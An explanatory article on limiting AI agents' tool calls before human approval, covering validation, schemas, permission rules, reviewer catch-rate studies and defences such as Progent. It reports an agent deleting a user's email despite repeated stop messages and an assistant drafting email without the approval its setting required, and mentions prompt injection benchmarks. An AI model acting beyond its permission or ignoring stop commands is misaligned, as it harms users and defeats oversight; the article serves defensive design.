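# Limiting what an AI agent can request before a human approves it

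## What happens between an agent's request and a human's approval

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by calling software tools, often over many steps. It may read files, send email, change database records or move money. Some of these actions are hard to undo, so many products make the agent wait for a person's approval before taking them. Approval offers little protection if the request is too large or vague to judge, and few people read their fortieth request of the afternoon as closely as their first. Much of the protection therefore comes from ordinary software that checks, caps and narrows requests before a reviewer sees them.

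### The path of one tool call

A model cannot access a file or a bank account by itself. It writes text, which can include a tool call, a structured request to run one tool. A tool call consists of the tool's name and its arguments, which are input values such as a recipient, a file path or an amount. *Tools* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol, an open specification for connecting models to outside software, gives the example of a tool named `get_weather` with the argument `location` set to "New York". Every tool also has a schema, a machine-readable description of the arguments it accepts.

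A tool call is text that the model writes, and it has no effect until the harness runs it. The harness is the program around the model that receives, checks and runs tool calls.

The first step is validation, an automatic check that the arguments have the right form and make sense. If a refund tool expects an amount and gets the word "all", validation fails. The error should go back to the model, which can often fix the call without help. In one example from the Model Context Protocol, the error message includes the current date and the rule that a departure date must be in the future, which gives the model enough information to try again.

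The harness then checks the call against numerical limits and against scope, which is the set of resources, recipients and effects that an agent or an approval covers. The software enforces hard limits, which the reviewer cannot override, while exceeding a soft limit only produces a warning, which the reviewer can override. After these checks, the harness refuses the call, runs it, or sends it to a person, which is called escalation. An escalated call waits at the approval gate for the person's answer.

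OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide for developers who build agents with the company's software, describes how this approval process works. Just before a tool runs, the harness checks that tool's approval rule, which may always require approval or may be a few lines of code that check the arguments. If approval is required and nobody has decided yet, the harness records the call without running it. At the end of the turn, the run pauses with a list of the calls awaiting approval. Once a person has approved or rejected a call, the run resumes from its saved state, possibly much later. A rejection can include a note to the model.

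A reviewer's decision can also apply to later calls. In OpenAI's software, an "always approve" decision covers later calls of the same tool until the run ends. A reviewer who chooses it after seeing one reasonable refund also approves any later refunds in that run, whatever their size.

For a full sequence in a working product, Claude Code is a useful case. It is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, and its harness also runs agents that other developers build. Anthropic documents six steps for each call:

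1. Hooks, which are checks that the developer writes. A hook can deny the call or pass it on.
2. Deny rules. A match blocks the call, even if a hook allowed it.
3. Ask rules. A match sends the call to the approval callback, a function through which the developer's program can put the question to a person.
4. The permission mode, a setting for the whole session. The loosest mode approves nearly everything that gets this far.
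5. Allow rules. A match normally runs the call.
6. The approval callback again, for whatever remains.

The sequence settles conflicts between rules. Anthropic explains that a broad deny rule blocks every call it matches, including calls that a narrower allow rule would let through. An administrator can therefore ban a whole group of commands without checking for exceptions added later.

### An invented refund request

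Suppose, as an invented example, that a billing error at an online shop charged 1,200 customers twice. The shop asks its support agent to refund them, and the agent's first tool call looks like this:

```
refund_orders
  status: "paid"
  period: "last month"
  reason: "duplicate charge"
```

The filter matches all 61,000 paid orders of the month. The reasoning isn't absurd, since that set includes all the double charges, but acting on it could refund the shop's takings for the month. An action that goes beyond the agent's task is overreach, and it can happen without bad intent or an outside attacker.

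The sample approval prompt in OpenAI's guide prints the agent's name, the tool's name and the raw arguments, then asks for a yes or no. If a reviewer saw this call in that format, they could tell that money will move, that the agent has picked the orders by a filter, and what reason it gives. The prompt wouldn't show the number 61,000, the total, or the figure of 1,200, and it wouldn't indicate whether "refund" means the second charge or the whole order. The reason looks reassuring, but it is a label that the model wrote and has no effect on which orders are selected. Someone who knows the shop's monthly volume might get suspicious, but most people would see what they expected, a support agent asking to refund duplicate charges.

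This prompt follows the standard advice. The Model Context Protocol recommends that applications show the user a tool's inputs before sending the call, and this prompt shows all of them, but it doesn't show the call's effect. A preview, which shows what a tool call would change before the change is final, would have included the count.

### Why the reviewer comes last

The 61,000-order call should never have reached a person. It is well formed, so a check of form alone lets it through, but a hard limit on orders per call would stop it, as would a scope that covers only the affected accounts. In either case, the harness refuses the call and returns the reason, and the model can then look up the double charges and submit a new request for the 1,200 customers. The reviewer can then spend their time checking whether the customers and amounts are right. Software can count 61,000 matches, but it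 can't detect that the count is wrong unless somebody supplies the expected figure or a ceiling.

Developers can unintentionally put human review before validation. The Model Context Protocol requires the server, the program that offers the tool, to validate all inputs. It only recommends that the client, the program on the agent's side, ask for confirmation before sending the call to the server. If a developer does only this, a person reviews the call before it is validated. When the server rejects the call, the model rewrites the arguments, and the person has to review a request much like the one they just approved. These repeated reviews can lead to approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests accumulate, and so to a lower catch rate, the share of harmful requests that a reviewer or an automatic check stops. The client already has the tool's schema, so it can check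 the form of the arguments before asking for approval.

A check can also fail because some calls never reach it. In Anthropic's sequence, a call that an allow rule approves skips the callback. If the shop's developers write their refund ceiling into the callback, next to the question for the reviewer, and a colleague later puts the refund tool on the allow list to cut down on prompts, refunds will skip both the ceiling and the reviewer. Anthropic warns that checks in the callback are "silently bypassed" in this situation and points developers to hooks, which run for those calls too.

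OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* tells developers to put validation next to the tool that has the side effect. For agents that do authorised security testing, the guide says the harness should first compare the target, action, arguments, caller's identity and time window with a written scope. It should then deny anything outside that scope and pause ambiguous or high-risk actions for a person to review. If the review times out, the call should not run.

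### An instruction is not a gate

All of this assumes that the harness enforces the rule about stopping. Users often put the rule in the prompt instead, where it can be lost. This happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta's superintelligence lab. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that manages a person's email, calendar and other accounts. She had told it to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". In posts that Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog, Yue wrote that this had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier part of a long conversation so that the model can continue. The condensed version no longer contained her instruction.

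The agent began deleting Yue's email. A screenshot shows her asking at 6:00 pm what it was doing, telling it at 6:01 not to do that, and typing "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the agent kept issuing commands. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was running on. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of messages, but a conference speaker quoted by Ahmed (2026) in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* said it deleted the entire inbox. The speaker's claim is probably too strong, since one command in the screenshot excluded recent mail and a list of messages to keep.

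Compaction is Yue's own explanation, but the lesson would hold even if the cause were different. Her instruction and her stop messages were text for the model to read, so they could influence only what it tried to do. An approval gate on the delete tool would have been in the harness's settings, which compaction does not affect, and the first deletion would have waited for her approval. Anthropic makes the same distinction for Claude Code, where instructions shape what the model attempts and the harness enforces the permission rules.

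Yan (2026) opens *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with this incident, then builds the missing component as a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and its tools. The proxy forwards each call, blocks it or asks the user. If several rules match, it applies the most restrictive one. If no rule applies, or the proxy cannot classify a tool with confidence, it asks the user.

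An approval gate alone might not have served Yue very well either. It could have produced hundreds of prompts, one per message, or a single prompt to delete everything before a certain date. The single prompt would have had the same problem as the refund filter.

### How common the mechanisms are

Most agent products now include some form of these controls. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) reviewed the public documentation of 21 production systems as of April 2026 and found runtime approval in 15, scope settings in 16 and written policies in 14.

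The figure for written policies overstates enforcement because it includes files of plain-language rules that the harness only feeds to the model. Those rules work only if the model follows them, as was the case with Yue's inbox. By Wang and colleagues' count, 5 of 14 production policy layers work this way. The approval figure also combines different levels of detail, since some products show a file change in full while others ask little more than whether to allow "this action". Wang and colleagues list OpenClaw under both runtime approval and scope settings, including lists of tools that each agent may or may not use, so a user can be relying on a sentence in the prompt even when the product offers an enforced control.

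Documentation also cannot show how a control behaves in use. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents from two companies in May and June 2026 and reviewed 21 proposed permission systems, nearly all from research papers. They judged the proposals on three qualities: low effort for the user, a formal specification (rules written in a precise notation that software can apply), and deterministic enforcement, in which fixed code or the user, rather than another AI model, decides whether a call complies. Five proposals combine low effort with deterministic enforcement, but none of the 21 fully achieves all three qualities. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission after setting it.

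The commercial agents did better on later changes but worse on almost everything else. They tended either to prompt the user often or to rely on an automatic reviewer that the user could barely see or control. In its ordinary chat mode, ChatGPT asked before every action that a permission covered, and users could not approve anything in advance. In agent mode, ChatGPT controls a remote browser. Michael and Roesner found no way to set permissions in this mode, and ChatGPT opened Gmail freely.

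The Claude chatbot lets users set each permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Researchers found that with "Needs approval" selected, Claude created an email draft without asking, and the logged tool call was tagged as requiring no approval. When asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from the prompt. An unsent draft does little harm, and how often this happens is unknown because the researchers could not see inside the product. But the user had chosen the strictest setting short of blocking the tool, and no option switched off the automatic approvals. OpenAI's Codex had a comparable automatic reviewer, but it was an explicit setting that was off by default.

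## How much human reviewers catch

An approval gate protects people only if the reviewer notices the requests that should be rejected. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 participants stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous commands.

### One planted command per session

Anthropic hired testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built test environment where permission prompts appeared. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

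The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 planted commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic compared them with auto mode, a setting where an automated classifier reviews each tool call in the user's place and tries to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved and allowed only 6 that they had blocked.

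On these counts, adding a human reviewer to the classifier would have caught few additional commands. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, about 5%. That is well below their overall rate, so these commands were probably harder for people to recognise too.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but each tester met only one planted command, so the figures compare different testers and don't track one person getting tired. People who click through prompts quickly may also be more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt. Anthropic does not say how it timed the swap or how many testers were in each group.

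The setting also makes it hard to apply the 13.6% to ordinary work. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they had less reason to be careful. On the other hand, they knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous, so subtler ones might have been caught even less often. With only one such command per tester, the experiment gives a fairly precise average but cannot show whether some people are reliably good at catching them. The participants' background is also a little unclear, because Anthropic calls them professional testers in its text but developers in a chart caption.

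The comparison with auto mode counts only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%. Anthropic gives no figure from the experiment for harmless commands blocked by mistake. It also published the results in the announcement that made auto mode the default on most of its plans. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) found it easy to believe that the classifier beats constant human confirmation, but noted that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

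Anthropic also has some evidence from real use. It had a model grade any harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The groups were not randomly assigned, so the users and their tasks may have differed in other ways, but the difference is in the same direction as in the experiment.

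### Why fewer requests would not be enough

Even at the start of a session, the testers missed about 83% of the planted commands, so fatigue was not the whole problem. On these figures, cutting the number of prompts might raise a reviewer's catch rate from 5% towards 17%. That is worth having, and in the mathematical model of reviewer fatigue in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), sending a person more requests can make the whole system less safe. But a reviewer who catches 17% is still a weak safeguard, so what a request contains has to change too.

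The invented refund prompt leaves out the 61,000 orders, so a fresh reviewer is no better able to spot them than a tired one. Some real prompts have the same defect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) draws on 290 reports, 31 of which involve prompts that show a command but not its effect on the user's files.

People caught far more in a study by Yan, where every prompt described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. The participants had no professional software background. In one group, 34 people allowed or denied each of 18 actions in an agent's simulated day, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. They blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required. Like Anthropic's testers, they had nothing real at stake, which suggests that indifference alone doesn't explain the testers' low rate.

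Still, the wording of the prompts is only one of several differences between the two studies. Yan's participants saw 18 prompts, more than a third of which were overreach, and supervising the agent was their only job. Anthropic's testers had to spot one bad prompt while finishing a coding task. Yan's results also varied widely by action. Of the 34 people, 27 refused to let the agent post publicly that the user was travelling, but only 4 refused an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. Some of those who allowed the call probably thought it was a good idea, so not every approval counted as a miss was due to inattention.

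*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compares a request that states an action's consequence with a log containing the same evidence. Reviewers who saw the stated consequence made fewer unsafe approvals, understood more and decided faster. The sample was too small to be sure of the difference in approvals, but the faster decisions suggest that a more informative request need not take longer to review.

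### What a 97% approval rate shows

Outside the experiment, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex. That may well be true, but the approval rate alone can't prove it, because most requests are probably harmless and a careful reviewer should approve them.

An approval rate doesn't show how many harmful requests a reviewer catches. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 requests are harmful. A perfect reviewer would approve 9,990 requests, or 99.9%. A reviewer who rejected only one of the harmful requests would approve 9,999, or 99.99%. The second reviewer misses nine of the ten harmful requests, yet the two approval rates differ by only 0.09 percentage points. The 3% of prompts that users reject aren't necessarily the harmful ones either, since people also reject requests because they have changed their minds or want the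 job done another way. Measuring a catch rate requires knowing which requests were harmful, and the planted commands made that possible.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of single permission requests, so they are clearly willing to say no. Part of the gap must exist because people can dislike a plan for many reasons unrelated to danger. But a plan is also easier to judge, because it describes the work in terms of the user's goals, while a single command often makes sense only to someone who remembers what the agent was trying to do.

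Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off. About 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are text instructions to the operating system. In a session without prompts, human reviewers catch nothing at the approval step, and the 97% figure excludes those sessions.

Data from code review are just as hard to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed code changes) from AI coding agents. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of a reviewer's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth. These rates are far lower than 97% partly because a review can also end in a comment or a request for changes. The number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Approval of human-written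 pull requests in the same repositories declined over the period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. The agents' pull requests did not get smaller either.

Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation, rather than well-founded trust, as the reason some reviewers approved more of the agents' work over time. They argue that reviewers with good reason to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as closely, whereas the reviewers whose approval rates rose also tended to comment less. But comments often record problems, so better code would draw fewer of them from an equally careful reader. The agents received updates during the study, so their code may have improved, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality. The typical wait between the opening of a pull request and its review also grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but they attribute this mostly to time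 in the queue.

### What developers report about their own attention

Usage data show what people clicked, but not whether they read the prompt. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and used the findings to write a survey. Of the 115 practitioners who completed the survey, 107 answered the questions about permissions.

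Respondents could pick several descriptions of how they handle requests. 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues consider an underestimate because people were reporting on themselves. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests". Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of using an agent to work faster.

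About three-quarters of respondents (76.6%) look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. This is a sensible use of limited attention, but it works only when the risk is visible. The invented refund request looks routine, so it may not get a closer look.

Salerno and colleagues recruited unpaid volunteers through professional contacts and social media, so people with strong views on permissions may be overrepresented. Their findings still suggest that software that learns from past decisions should not treat forty clicks on "allow" as a lasting preference, because the user may have been tired or in a hurry.

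Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found little sign that those who check an agent's code carefully also check its actions more carefully than others do. They asked about seven types of action, including reading passwords or other sensitive files, running destructive commands and contacting outside services. Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 64 (61%) often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 67% among the other developers, and the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

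Wu and colleagues describe this as a habit rather than a mistake, since it can be reasonable to approve a familiar, low-risk action without close review. The 61% includes anyone who did so for at least one of the seven types of action. Across all respondents, the share for any single type ranged from 21% for reading sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. The answers are self-reported, and the sample doesn't represent developers in general. The team discarded nearly two-thirds of the 583 submissions, mostly because people had finished implausibly fast.

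Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such knowledge. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more freely. On this evidence, warning reviewers about the dangers is unlikely to make them read more closely.

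Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what changed in a file, were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without scrutiny. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, whereas a permission prompt requires them to predict an action's effect. Developers who read diffs may just be more careful, so the survey can't confirm this explanation, but it is consistent with the case for changing what requests contain.

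Self-reports of careful reading also deserve some doubt, because people can be confident and wrong. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory study in which 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but broke one of the requirements. The instructions had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, and in 34 of the other 43 they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

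These participants were reviewing finished code and could test it, so their success rate is weak evidence about permission prompts. The time they needed is more relevant. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself, but few people will spend even five minutes on a prompt that interrupts their work. Alertness may also have faded after a single uneventful task, though the numbers are small. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

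### Whether using agents erodes the skill to oversee them

In the same study, participants who were more skilled at the underlying task fixed more defects. Beginners in Python, the programming language used, fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. If catching errors depends on this skill, anything that reduces it will also make human approval less effective.

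*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that using agents weakens people's ability to oversee them. A good overseer needs to know the task, think critically and keep track of what the system is doing, and people maintain these abilities by doing the work themselves. An agent takes over that work and leaves the person to approve steps that arrive faster than anyone can study them. The person gets out of practice and is then least prepared for the rare, serious error that the approval was there to catch.

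Mitchell and colleagues speculate that hasty approval could reinforce itself. Developers often use people's approval to train or evaluate AI systems. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds fluent, training could favour agents that write confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make hasty approval even more likely. Mitchell and colleagues have not observed this feedback loop in a deployed agent.

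The idea that automation weakens human oversight is much older than AI agents. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation", in which the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the harder it becomes for the operator to step in when the machine fails. In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris described the "out-of-the-loop" problem, in which people who passively monitor a system perform poorly when they have to take over. Much of the newer evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite for lost skill and weaker thinking comes from other kinds of AI, such as tools that help doctors during colonoscopies and chatbots that help people write essays. Approving tool calls resembles these activities in some ways, but none of this research tested it.

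The evidence on reviewing agents' work is thinner. Some of it is developers' complaints that reviewing is dull and repetitive. The main study, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), is based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom worked at the same technology company as the researchers. (Passi is an author of both papers.) The developers found agent-written code hard to review and used shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Interviews can document these shortcuts, but they can't show that anyone's skill has declined.

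In *(Im)Paired Programming*, a randomised experiment by Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), 54 computer science students built a small web game. Some worked with an agent that edited their code directly, others with a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The agent group finished faster and more accurately but scored much lower on questions about their own code, even though they could review each edit and read the agent's summaries. Agent users who pasted in prompts or accepted edits automatically tended to understand less. The experiment measured how well students understood code they had just produced, not whether they lost skill over months. Still, a reviewer who doesn't understand the work is badly placed to judge the agent's next request.

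Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a plan is under way. This explains why adapting would be harder, but it doesn't show that people would fail to adapt. Dissanayake and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether people adapt. Participants with more experience of AI agents were no better at fixing silent defects, so people do not seem to adapt through use alone. But after the first three tasks the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done, and the number of silent defects fixed rose from 10 of 36 in the first round to 18 of 35 in the second. Practice may explain some of the improvement and feedback the rest, but reviewers at an approval gate seldom get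 feedback, since a person who approves a bad request may never find out that it was bad.

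## Checking the inputs of a request before anyone sees it

A reviewer deciding whether 1,200 customers are owed money should not also have to spot a wrong order number. Validation can catch such errors before the request reaches the reviewer. A schema checks the form of the arguments, and semantic checks compare their values with known facts, such as the charges in the shop's ledger.

### A schema and a ledger check for refunds

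In the invented example, the agent could try to refund all 61,000 paid orders because the refund tool accepted a filter. The shop can replace the filter with a list of order numbers. In JSON Schema, a standard notation for describing structured data, the new rules look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order_ids": {
      "type": "array",
      "items": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^ORD-[0-9]{7}$"},
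      "minItems": 1,
      "maxItems": 2000,
      "uniqueItems": true
    },
    "reason": {"enum": ["duplicate charge", "returned", "not delivered"]},
    "note": {"type": "string", "maxLength": 200}
  },
  "required": ["order_ids", "reason"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

Each order number must be "ORD-" followed by seven digits, and no number may appear twice. The reason must be one of three phrases, and the note can't exceed 200 characters. The last line forbids any field the schema doesn't list. The limit of 2,000 orders only keeps the call to a manageable size, and the ceiling on how many refunds one approval should cover is a separate decision.

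The agent's original call now fails immediately. It contains two fields that the schema doesn't list, `status` and `period`, and it lacks `order_ids`. The harness returns an error: "This tool does not accept `status` or `period`. List each order in `order_ids`. You can find orders with `search_charges`." The agent searches the charge records and submits 1,200 order numbers.

All 1,200 have the right form, so they pass the schema. Whether the orders exist, belong to the case and were in fact charged twice is a matter for the ledger. A short validator can look it up:

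```python
def check_double_charges(order_ids, case, ledger):
    accepted, rejected = [], []
    for order_id in order_ids:
        order = ledger.get(order_id)
        if order is None:
            rejected.append((order_id, "no such order"))
        elif order.customer not in case.customers:
            rejected.append((order_id, "customer not in this case"))
        elif len(order.open_charges) != 2:
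            rejected.append((order_id, "does not have two open charges"))
        else:
            accepted.append((order_id, order.open_charges[1].amount))
    return accepted, rejected
```

The case is the shop's file on the billing error and lists the affected customers. The harness supplies it, so the agent can't get an order through by naming a different case. An open charge is a payment that the shop has not refunded. The validator takes each amount from the ledger rather than from the agent, so the model can't miscopy a figure in a list of 1,200.

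Of the 1,200 proposed refunds, 1,188 pass and 12 fail. In each failure, the customer had placed several orders that month, and the agent picked one that the shop had charged only once. Each failed refund goes back to the agent with the reason it failed. A reviewer would have had little chance of finding these 12, since they look just like the others.

Some systems use a language model to check whether a tool call's arguments make sense. *Gecko* (2026), a simulation environment for refining agents' tool calls, does this and prompts the model to accept an argument when uncertain. That is reasonable in a simulation, where a wrong call does no harm. For refunds, the software can get a definite answer from the ledger, and it should reject a request if it can't find the order.

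### Narrow tools and general tools

The ledger check works because the refund tool is narrow. It does one thing, and each order number refers to a record that software can look up. A general tool, such as one that runs any database query or shell command, takes an argument that is itself a small program. With direct access to the shop's database, the agent could have made the same mistake like this:

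```sql
UPDATE payments SET status = 'refunded' WHERE status = 'paid';
```

A schema can confirm that a statement is text and isn't too long, but the validator also has to work out what the statement would do. This is partly possible for a database query, because software can parse the statement, refuse anything that changes data, or count the matching rows. Shell commands are harder to check because they can run other programs and build new commands as they go. Filters that search the text for dangerous commands miss many of the effects. Wang and colleagues give the example of deleting all `.tmp` files in a project directory. Whether that is safe depends on how the user works with those files, which the command doesn't show.

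An agent with only narrow tools can do only what a developer anticipated. If the billing error had also corrupted some delivery addresses, an agent with only a refund tool could do nothing about them, while an agent with database access might find and fix them. A long list of narrow tools is also awkward, and Anthropic's *Define tools* advises developers to consolidate related operations into fewer tools.

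Developers can combine tools without loosening the checks on their arguments. *Improving tool-call reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12* (Caldeira, 2026) describes one bank-transfer tool that handles both internal and wire transfers. Its schema requires each call to match exactly one of two sets of fields, so the agent can't mix an internal destination account with international bank details. Developers can also separate reading from writing. The shop could let its agent run any read-only query to find the double charges but require the narrow tool for paying refunds. A bad query could still expose private data, but it couldn't move money, and the ledger check would catch many of the errors it caused.

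### Progent's rules over tools and arguments

A tool that is safe for one task may be too broad for another. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that restricts an agent's tools to what its current task requires. Each of the system's rules allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments. These can compare numbers, limit a list's length, check whether a value is in a permitted set or match a text pattern. In the paper's running example, the agent may read emails only if it asks for the 20 most recent, and may send Slack messages only to the user, Alice.

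For each call, Progent applies the forbid rules before the allow rules and blocks anything that no rule covers. A rule can also specify what happens to a blocked call. Progent can stop the agent, ask the user or, by default, return an error with the reason for the refusal and an instruction to try other tools or arguments. Fixed code makes each decision, so a persuasive message in an email can't cause it to make an exception.

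Writing rules by hand for every task would be impractical, so a language model drafts them from the user's request before the agent has read any outside material. As the agent learns more, the model proposes changes to the rules. A solver, a program that checks logical statements, compares the old rules with the new ones. Changes that only remove permissions take effect automatically, while changes that would allow any new call need approval. In one set of tests, only 6% of changes needed approval, so a person would have had far fewer decisions to make than by reviewing every call.

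Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks of prompt injection attacks. The share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, which covers banking, Slack, travel and office work, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. The initial rules, without any later changes, cut the AgentDojo figure to 2.5%. A cruder defence that removed whole tools stopped fewer attacks and prevented more legitimate work.

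Most of these tests used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Newer models resist more attacks by themselves, so there are fewer left for the rules to prevent. But Progent still reduced successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 from 6.8% to 0.5%.

The 1.0% figure is for a user who approves every expansion of the rules. No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, but Shi and colleagues assumed this reviewer had strong security awareness and would never, for instance, allow payments to arbitrary recipients. Anthropic's testers blocked so few dangerous commands that the result with automatic approval is a better guide to what a careless user could expect.

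The benchmarks measure attacks, not overreach. A model asked to write rules for refunding double charges could make the same mistake as the shop's agent and allow refunds on all of last month's orders. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that people make errors when writing them by hand. It also warns that malicious text in a tool's results could lead the system to loosen its own rules. The solver would detect the change, but that helps only if the person or program in charge of approval refuses it.

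### Where to run the checks

Validation can start while the model is still writing. A model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and constrained decoding rules out any token that would break the schema. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes a booking tool that needs a number of passengers. Without the constraint, the model might write "two", but with it the argument is always a number. Anthropic tells developers that they then don't need to validate and retry calls, but that can be true only of the form of the calls. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends the same technique in *AGENTSEC02-BP02 Validate tool inputs and outputs* but says that it doesn't replace validation in the application.

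Constrained decoding doesn't even cover every rule about form. On AWS, it does not support limits on numbers or text length, and the only list-size rule it supports is a minimum of zero or one. The refund schema's limits of 2,000 orders and 200 characters would therefore need a later check. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* explains that most of its programming helpers remove unsupported limits from the schema and put them in the field's description. A developer could set a maximum of 500 and believe the software enforces it, when the model receives it only as advice. Some helpers do check the finished output against the original schema.

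In experiments, calls that fit their schema were still sometimes wrong. Chavan tested five small models on 14 tasks, and constrained decoding made every output fit its schema, up from 78.6% for the two weakest models. It also corrected some content, such as prices written as text. But one model still made only one of the two calls a task required, and another wrote "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." as the body of an email. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that adding the schema changed accuracy by 0.0 percentage points for models whose calls already had a valid format. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) gives examples of calls with the right function and argument types but the wrong values. Stronger models make fewer of these mistakes, but even a perfect schema doesn't show which orders the shop charged twice.

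Checks of meaning have to run later, in the harness or beside the tool. OpenAI places them beside the tool because, when several agents work in a chain, its software runs input checks only for the first agent and output checks only for the agent that writes the final answer. If the shop's support agent passed the refunds to a billing agent, which called the refund tool midway through the job, neither check would examine the call, but a check attached to the refund tool would.

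AWS gives a different reason for putting checks in code beside the tool. That code can test how fields relate to each other and use facts the model doesn't have, such as the current state of the ledger. AWS also suggests putting business rules, such as a maximum amount, in a gateway that calls pass through before reaching the tools, so that staff can audit and change the rules without touching the tool's code. It warns developers against validating only what users type and assuming that the model's own arguments are well formed.

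The shop should run the same validator twice. The harness runs it before the approval gate, because a check that runs only when the tool is called comes after the reviewer has decided. The tool runs it again just before paying, because a colleague may have refunded some of the orders by hand while the request was waiting.

### After a rejection

The harness could sometimes correct a call instead of rejecting it. Converting the text "2" to the number 2 is harmless, but replacing one of the 12 wrong order numbers with the customer's other order number is riskier, even if the guess is usually right. The software would then determine which payment is refunded, and the agent's record of its own request would be wrong. It is safer to return the 12 with an explanation and let the agent look up the order numbers again.

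The model has to receive the explanation of why its request was rejected. Under earlier versions of the Model Context Protocol, some applications did not pass validation errors on to the model. *Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors* (fredericbarthelet, 2025) describes the result in the code editor Cursor, which typically sent the same flight request, with a date in the past, three times. The protocol has since adopted the proposed fix, which returns these errors to the model.

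The content of the message matters too. Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, had two small models play 50 short text games, with up to four attempts at each. When an attempt failed, the models received different kinds of feedback:

| Feedback after a failed attempt | Qwen, games solved | Llama, games solved |
|---|---|---|
| Original error message | 14 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
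| Location of the error and the rejected command | 18 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| The same, plus a list of valid commands | 36 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

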